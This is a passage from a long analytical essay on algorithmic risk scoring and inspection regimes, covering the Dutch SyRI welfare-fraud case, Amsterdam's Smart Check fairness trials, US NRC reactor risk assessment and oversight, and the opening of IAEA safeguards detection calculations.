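The government gave the court a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly in a year, or a person with several lock-up garages and many newly registered vehicles. It also explained that rarer indicators earned more points. That rule is questionable if nothing else corrects for it, because a rare fact is evidence of fraud only if it is more common among fraudsters than among honest claimants. If 1% of each group rent several garages, renting them is not evidence of fraud. An indicator that applies to 60% of fraudsters and 20% of honest claimants is much more common, but it triples the odds of fraud. The government said that its inspectorate had validated the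 model and verified the indicators in practice, but it did not show the court how.

### What SyRI found

The best-documented project took place in Capelle aan den IJssel, a town near Rotterdam. It produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to a list of 41 addresses, according to a written exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for social affairs (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018). In a follow-up exchange, the state secretary admitted that, as far as she could trace, nobody had investigated any case because of those reports (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020).

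The government gave two explanations. According to a draft of the project's final report, most of the signals repeated what officials already knew or were out of date. In Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), the state secretary said instead that wrong entries in some data fields had kept the links between files from working properly. Both may be true. The ministry had received the final report in March 2018 but published nothing until June 2019, when it released the draft by mistake. The final version left out the draft's statement that SyRI had led to no investigations, and the state secretary could not find out why.

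The Capelle project as a whole reported much better results, but not all of them came from SyRI. Minutes of the LSI, the national steering group for such projects, record violations worth more than €1.1 million, mostly savings on welfare payments. The project also investigated 113 files that the agencies had selected by sharing data without SyRI, and 51 of these contained violations. Crediting SyRI with the full €1.1 million would repeat the mistake of crediting telephone records with every plot in which they played some part.

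Other projects provided little more evidence. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, five municipalities asked to use SyRI in its first five years; two projects were carried out and three were cancelled. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Rotterdam's mayor had stopped one project because "it went too far", and that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud elsewhere.

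### The judgment of February 2020

Several civil-rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the SyRI law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if doing so has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as the country's economic well-being.

The Hague District Court agreed with the government that fighting fraud was an important aim. The claimants did not contest the government's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. These figures measured all fraud, not the part that SyRI would prevent. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results, but the court replied that European case law did not require the state to establish a measure's effectiveness beforehand. This was generous, since SyRI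 had already been in use for several years.

The government lost because the court found no fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. To assess that balance, the court needed to know how serious the intrusion was and whether the flags had sound grounds. The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning whose results are hard to explain. The government called it a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court could not tell which description was accurate because the government had disclosed neither the model nor any other information that would let the judges check. It assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

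The secrecy also weakened the law's safeguards. A person named in a risk report could hardly contest reasons they did not know. Nobody outside the government could check whether the indicators were biased against poor people or immigrants, which was a concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The inspectorate's analysts checked for false positives, but their method was also secret. No independent body reviewed projects in advance. Each agency decided whether its own data were necessary, and nobody had to assess the combined effect of all the files. The steering group could only advise the minister, and its members came from bodies with an interest in finding fraud.

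The court concluded that it could not find the intrusion proportionate "without insight into the risk indicators and the risk model" or compensating safeguards. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The court did not find that the model was inaccurate or discriminatory, and it held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8. It refused to order the government to publish the model, and it left in force the separate provision that lets agencies share data without SyRI.

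The state secretary justified the secrecy by saying that offenders could adapt their behaviour if they knew the method. This concern has some merit for indicators that a cheat can easily change, such as which bank account he declares. But the government could have withheld the model from the public and still shown it to an independent reviewer sworn to secrecy.

### What a wrong flag cost

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare support. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Most of the accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants.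 The accusations left families in debt, pushed some into poverty and led the government to resign in 2021.

The algorithm caused only part of the damage. Officials could demand that a family repay all its support over a small paperwork mistake, so a parent on a low income could suddenly owe far more than she earned. These harsh recovery rules made each false positive much more expensive, and a better model would not have changed the rules.

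### Smart Check and its training data

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city had previously used the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. FNV, the trade union federation that joined the SyRI case, reports that 158 municipalities used the scorecard from 2004 and that past work as a builder or hairdresser could count against an applicant.

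Under the existing procedure, a caseworker read each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

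The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about an application, so that officials can see which facts raised the score. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The threshold for an investigation was a score of 0.56.

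The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. This creates label bias, meaning that the recorded answers the model learns from are distorted. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 have made a serious error, and that officials investigate half of the faulty claims in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The files will then contain 50 errors from the first and 25 from the second. A model that treats every other claim as correct will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although the two differ only in the share of faulty claims that officials investigated.

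Smart Check's developers avoided that mistake by using only completed investigations, but the data could still skew the model's predictions because they contained no outcomes for applications that nobody had investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that assigning this label was partly subjective.

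Label bias can favour the group that officials suspect too easily. If caseworkers send one group to investigators on weak grounds, a larger share of the investigations into that group will find nothing, and a model trained on the results will rate the group as fairly low-risk. This may have happened in Amsterdam. The city found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Nobody has shown that the first pattern caused the second.

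### Four measures of fairness

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Men were 14% more likely than women to receive a wrong flag, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The comparison by Dutch nationality depended on how the testers measured fairness:

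| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of harmless applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appeared to discriminate against foreigners by one measure and against the Dutch by another. It was much more likely to flag a harmless application from a non-Dutch applicant than one from a Dutch applicant, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

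These measures conflict because the two groups had different base rates in the data. Dividing the second row of the table by the fourth gives the share of applications that were harmless, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. The base rates of investigation-worthy applications were therefore 47% and 60%. The false positive rate in the last row depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value:

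False positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value]

Suppose that the city had made the model equally sensitive for both groups, at 50%, and its flags equally reliable, with two in three correct. The false positive rates would be:

Dutch: 0.5 × (0.47 ÷ 0.53) × 0.5 = 22%

Non-Dutch: 0.5 × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) × 0.5 = 37.5%

To equalize these rates, the city would have to miss more faulty applications from non-Dutch people or accept that a flag was more likely to be correct for one group than for the other. All three measures can match only if the base rates are equal or the model wrongly flags no one. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even if it cannot close them all, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it describes every gain on one fairness measure as a loss on another.

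The extent of the conflict also depends on whether the base rates are accurate. If caseworkers had applied the "investigation-worthy" label more readily to non-Dutch applicants, part of the gap between 47% and 60% would be an error in the data. No fairness formula can detect this error, because all of them are calculated as if the labels were correct.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that no group should carry more than its share. It argued that equal reliability of flags across groups would measure the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The choice about who should bear the errors was defensible but political, and the city council learned of the project only in the month the live pilot was due to start.

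### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to those from people with Western ones. For harmless applications they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged similar shares of both groups, and in internal tests it appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

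The correction widened the gap in the reliability of flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also increased the excess of wrong flags among full-time parents, a group the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages for two large groups could hide unfairness to smaller ones, such as migrant women.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but went ahead.

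The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, while the share that found a problem barely differed from the caseworkers' share. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

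The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the municipal research site, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old selection, which would rule out a direct comparison, but the joint investigation describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications alongside the model.

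The city may also have had too few cases to tell whether the reversed bias was real. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and about 98 women (12.2%), a relative difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. In smaller groups, it would do so more often.

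The number of investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low. A model trained on cases that were mostly faulty will tend to give high scores to ordinary applicants, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Raising the threshold could have prevented the increase in investigations, but it would not have removed the model's bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The council agreed with him in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

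*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the national public Algorithm Register, was last edited in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still claims that it selects applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. Those claims predate the pilot results, so a reader of the register would not learn why the city abandoned the model.

### The case for scoring

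After Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to selection by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their choices to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than officials whose bias nobody has systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

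The other alternatives also have drawbacks. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant, which treated everyone alike but intruded on them all. Random selection would spread the burden evenly, but nearly all the investigations would find no fraud. If 3% of applications are fraudulent and investigators choose 70 out of 1,000 at random, they will find about two frauds and investigate 68 other people needlessly. Caseworkers did far better than that, although most of their investigations found nothing.

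A city can test a model on thousands of old applications and change it before it affects anybody, which is much harder to do with the habits of dozens of officials. This is the best argument for using a model, and Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building one. But the argument supports measuring how applications are selected for investigation, which the city could do without automating the selection. It could investigate a small random sample each year to estimate the true base rate and how many errors caseworkers miss. The sample would also provide the unbiased training data that Smart Check lacked.

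De Zwart told the city that it had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and he did not think better data would settle the matter. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. On the evidence of the pilot, he was right about Smart Check, because the model found problems no more often than caseworkers did and so gave the city little reason to accept a new kind of error.

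### The present rules

Dutch law still allows welfare-fraud scoring. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits profiling, but the authority must have a legal basis, collect no more data than necessary and assess the risks of high-risk processing in advance. A scoring system may fall under the ban even if an official confirms each result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if those who receive it rely on it heavily.

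The Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, examined nine government algorithms and found that only three fully met its standards. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of privacy compliance in the ten largest cities, reports that municipalities are using algorithms more often.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including registration with the European Commission. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The EU has since postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

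## Reactor accident probabilities and nuclear plant inspection

Unlike Smart Check, which scored welfare applicants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, scores power plants. A wrong score may cost a company money, but it does not lead to anyone being accused of fraud. The NRC's main difficulty is that meltdowns are too rare to check a meltdown probability against, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of a plant's parts.

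In 1975 the NRC presented a calculation of reactor accident probabilities as evidence that nuclear power was safe, but less than four years later it withdrew much of its support for the calculation. Since 2000 it has used similar calculations more narrowly, to decide how much extra inspection each plant needs.

### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which overheating damages the nuclear fuel. Engineers calculate it in four steps:

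1. They list the initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each initiating event they draw an event tree. It runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, until every path ends in a safe reactor or a damaged core.
3. For each safety system they draw a fault tree. It runs backward from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.
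4. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then add the paths together.

Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and then needs emergency cooling. It has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 1 time in 100. The event tree has one branch, where the cooling works or fails. The fault tree shows that the cooling fails only if both pumps do. The core damage frequency is:

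0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year, or once in 200,000 years

This multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. But a flood could drown both, or a mechanic could fit the wrong part to both. Suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that also disables the other pump. The probability that both fail is then:

(0.01 × 0.1) + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

The core damage frequency rises to 0.000054 per year, or once in about 18,500 years, which is 11 times the first estimate. Adding a third identical pump would cut the first estimate a hundredfold, but if the shared cause disabled all three pumps, it would cut the second by only about 7%. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common cause failure. Such failures can also undermine risk models for AI that treat several similar safeguards as independent.

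### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a study of accident risks to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, directed the $3 million project with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. According to an NRC history, some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. Others had doubts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

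The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

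After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, and especially its executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them.

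One of their examples concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The study had to estimate the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. It began with two simple models, using a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for a single rod:

| Assumption | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| The rods fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |
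| In 1% of cases where one fails, all three fail | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The study's answer, the geometric mean of the two | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The first model leaves out common causes, and Lewis and colleagues considered its result absurdly low. Averaging the two models' results in this way made the final answer a thousand times lower than the second model's. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

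They preferred an estimate by NRC staff that used operating experience. During a test, a plant in Germany had found its rapid shutdown system out of order, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. If each failure lasted two weeks before a test revealed it, the system would be unavailable for this fraction of the time:

(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) = 0.00006

That was four to five times the study's estimate. A single failure is thin evidence, but it at least came from a real reactor.

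The study had given its final result an uncertainty factor of five, so an accident probability stated as 1 in a million could be anywhere from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 200,000. Lewis and colleagues thought five was too small but could not supply a better figure. The study had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, some of which lacked a safety feature that cut one of the calculated risks tenfold.

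Operating experience was too limited to establish how likely a core melt was. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one, but even at a true rate of 1 in 100 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5%. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was far below the upper limit set by operating experience.

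Some errors in the study exaggerated the risk. For example, it gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, had done its own review. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Even if that is right, a factor of four is a lot of uncertainty for a number that the NRC had used to compare nuclear power with other dangers.

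The reviewers still recommended wider use of the method, especially for ranking risks. The study had identified a check valve, which allows water to flow only one way, as the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one of the two reactors it examined. By 1978 the problem had already been dealt with at the reactors that had it. Engineers could see that the valve needed attention without knowing the exact probability of a meltdown.

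### The NRC's retreat and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, agreed that outside experts had not reviewed the study adequately, and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to send the Lewis report with every copy of the study.

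This correction was much better than those in the earlier cases. It took a little over three years, and the NRC notified those who had received the original and kept the parts of the work that had survived review. The NRC also commissioned a peer review of the study's successor, which assessed five plants and appeared in draft in 1989.

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Reactor Safety Study had found that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error, and transients, which are disturbances such as the loss of a pump. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The accident involved all three. The pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back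 the emergency cooling. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but a single event could not show whether its estimate of the overall probability of an accident was accurate.

### From colours to extra inspections

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, the NRC rates plants using two kinds of information. Plants report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors report findings, which are failures by the operator. Each indicator and finding gets a colour. The colour of a finding about reactor safety depends on how much the failure added to the core damage frequency:

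| Colour | Added core damage frequency per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

The Action Matrix, a five-column table, sets the response to these colours. A plant with only green ratings stays in the first column and receives the baseline inspections that every plant gets. Worse ratings move it to the right, where it faces more inspection. A plant in the last column is not allowed to operate.

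Suppose that inspectors at the two-pump plant find that one pump was out of order for 30 days because a mechanic had fitted the wrong part. During that time, core damage required only a loss of grid power and a failure of the other pump, so its frequency was 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year instead of the usual 0.000005. Averaged over a year, the increase is:

(0.0005 − 0.000005) × (30 ÷ 365) = 0.00004, or about 1 in 25,000

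This makes the finding yellow and moves the plant to the third column. An NRC team then examines the cause and checks whether it has affected other equipment. The finding would have been white if the pump had been broken for only a day, and green if it had been broken for half a day.

The colour also depends on whether the mechanic might have fitted the same wrong part to the second pump. Under the earlier assumption about shared causes, the second pump would fail about 1 time in 9 if the first had failed. The added frequency would be about 1 in 2,300, which is red. The plant would move to the fourth column and face a much broader inspection that included its management. An operator therefore has a strong reason to argue that a fault was isolated.

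Each of the middle colours covers a tenfold range, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two often still gets the same colour. The colours therefore suit these imprecise estimates better than a ranking of plants by exact probability would. If the NRC chooses the wrong colour, it usually inspects too much or too little, which it can correct later.

The indicators have a weaker link to risk. For unplanned shutdowns, the rating becomes white above 3 per 7,000 hours of operation, yellow above 6 and red above 25. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the boundary between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had previously met. A green rating therefore means that a plant performs about as well as most plants did in the past. The NRC set no yellow or red threshold for some indicators because it could not tie them directly to risk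 data.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin inner lining remained, which was not meant to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and the backup systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

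Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) found that the plant had received only green ratings from the start of the new process until the discovery. Yet the corrosion had probably been under way for at least four years, and there had been several signs of it:

- The unexplained leakage of cooling water was 0.06 gallons per minute or less until mid-1998. After a repair in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
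- Workers had to clean boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, they had seldom needed to.
- Boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.
- Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid. A company official said he had shown them to an NRC inspector, who did not recall seeing them.

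NRC inspectors knew about the leakage, the acid and the rust in the filters, but did not know what they meant. The permitted limit for unexplained leakage was 1 gallon per minute. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later estimated that the crack beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit, so no plant could have relied on the limit to detect the problem. Comparing the plant's leakage rate with its earlier rate would have been more useful, because it had at least doubled.

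The good ratings also reduced the chance of discovering the problem. NRC managers spent less time discussing plants they considered good performers. The new process excluded issues that the NRC considered minor from inspection reports, so the leakage no longer appeared in them. In 2000, the NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion control, because inspectors had rarely found time to use it.

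The NRC had one more chance to find the hole earlier. In 2001, after another plant discovered serious cracks, it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. This required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to issue it, which they could not get without shutting down the reactor. The NRC and FirstEnergy settled on mid-February.

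A risk calculation helped to justify the delay. GAO's consultants concluded that it understated the risk and lacked an uncertainty analysis. Even so, the calculated risk was higher than the NRC normally accepted. NRC staff had predicted the cracks in the tubes fairly well, but officials told GAO that the lid itself was "not on the radar screen". Lewis and colleagues had warned in 1978 that no event tree or fault tree can include everything. The Union of Concerned Scientists has objected more specifically that plant risk studies assume the reactor vessel cannot fail and that ageing does no damage.

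The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from mid-February. The lower estimate falls only about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had wanted to shut down. GAO estimated that replacement electricity during a routine six-week shutdown would cost $23 million, and that the two-year closure after the discovery cost about $640 million in total. Six out of six similar reactors had cracks, which was ample reason to inspect the seventh a few weeks early.

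The NRC objected that GAO's account lacked balance and ignored the NRC's need to rely on plants for complete and accurate information. It also rejected two recommendations: specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and a method of detecting early signs of decline, including in an operator's attitude to safety. The NRC thought the second would involve it in managing the plants, but GAO replied that it wanted the NRC only to analyse such signs. GAO seems right, since FirstEnergy had put off improving access to the lid for more than a decade, mainly because of cost, and none of the indicators measured that kind of decision.

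### Why green plants still get inspected

Baseline inspections continue at green plants partly because the colour ratings depend on them. Without inspections there would be no new findings, and a plant could stay green however badly it deteriorated. The plants themselves report the indicators, and they can report only problems they have noticed. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee says inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant problems.

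The accident record cannot replace inspection either. If 100 reactors each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of a decade without core damage is about 90%. If that frequency doubles at every reactor, the chance is still 82%. Regulators who waited for accidents would probably not notice the change for decades.

Outside assessments of the process have been fairly positive. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) reached the conclusion in its title, and the NRC generally agreed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, considers the process better than the one it replaced, noting in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* that the NRC now examines more separate areas of performance, and more often.

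The nuclear industry has argued that the process requires too much inspection of plants that perform well. Operators also pay for most of the NRC's budget through fees, so they gain financially from fewer inspections. In 2019, NRC staff proposed shortening some inspections and making others less frequent. The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered* reported that the industry's policy organization supported the proposal and that House Majority Leader Steny Hoyer, whose state has a nuclear plant, objected to it.

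### The cuts of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes to the Reactor Oversight Process. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls them the most substantial revisions since the process began. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), these changes, together with others from 2025 and some to the security program, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC cited better plant performance, advances in technology, a 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump. A typical plant was to keep the two inspectors stationed there.

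In early April the commissioners also changed the exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. By 2028 the plants will run these exercises themselves, and the NRC will observe instead of leading them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC cited 25 years of safe operation, but the absence of a meltdown in that time is weak evidence that the risk is low. About 100 reactors ran for those 25 years, or 2,500 reactor-years. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no core damage in that time is 78%, and at twice that frequency it is 61%. The NRC's inspection results are stronger evidence. Jeremy Groom, then acting head of its reactor regulation office, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "don't yield a lot of findings" because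 the plants now manage these areas well.

He may be right, but inspectors also had few findings at Davis-Besse. The NRC could test whether the cuts do harm by introducing them first at randomly chosen plants, then comparing the findings of later full inspections there with those at other plants. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, told Nilsen that a reduction was not bad in itself, but the NRC would need to evaluate whether it had done the right thing.

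That evaluation will be harder because the NRC changed its measure at the same time. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved new criteria for deciding which problems are more than minor. One commissioner wrote that the change would make decisions less subjective and more consistent, and that the NRC could adjust inspections again if it saw a significant decline in safety. But fewer inspection hours will probably produce fewer findings, and the new criteria may reduce the number further. A falling count could then look like an improvement even if the plants were getting worse.

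Critics worry more about the NRC's independence. Allison MacFarlane, a former chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator. She compared the cuts with the self-inspection that overlooked safety problems at Japan's Fukushima plant before its 2011 meltdown. The White House can now review the NRC's safety rules, and the executive order limits how long the agency may take to decide on licences. In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would combine its licensing and inspection teams, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The NRC expects this to improve coordination, but managers who must meet licensing deadlines may be less eager for inspectors to find problems.

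The commissioners kept one inspection on a regular schedule that it would otherwise have lost. Every three years, a team of two instead of four will check how well each plant identifies and fixes its own problems. Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes* puts this at about 35 hours a year. At Davis-Besse, the plant's program for identifying and fixing problems had failed to stop the leaks from recurring.

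## Quantities and detection probabilities in IAEA nuclear inspections

The NRC and a plant's operator may disagree about how much inspection is needed, but both want to avoid a meltdown. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), however, have to allow for the possibility that an operator is trying to deceive them. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their nuclear material.

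### From a promise to a quantity

To check whether treaty members were keeping their promises, the IAEA first had to define what breaking them would look like. Its standard agreement with members aims at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, so the agency needed numbers for both terms.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Like the training-compute thresholds in some AI laws, a significant quantity is an amount of an input, which is easier to measure than the harm.

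How quickly the agency needs to detect a diversion depends on how long a country would take to turn the material into weapon parts. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the agency's time goals (Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). The glossary gives the conversion times:

| Material | Time to convert it | Detection goal |
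|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A country could therefore finish converting separated plutonium before the detection deadline, though it would still have to assemble the bomb.

In the 1970s the agency's expert advisers added a target that inspectors should have a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. The time goals determine how often inspectors check the material, and the quantity and the detection probability determine how much they measure on each visit.

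Suppose that a store holds 200 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, the country must empty four of them, perhaps refilling them with something of the same weight. If inspectors measure n canisters chosen at random, the chance that they miss all four is:

[(200 − n) ÷ 200] × [(199 − n) ÷ 199] × [(198 − n) ÷ 198] × [(197 − n) ÷ 197]

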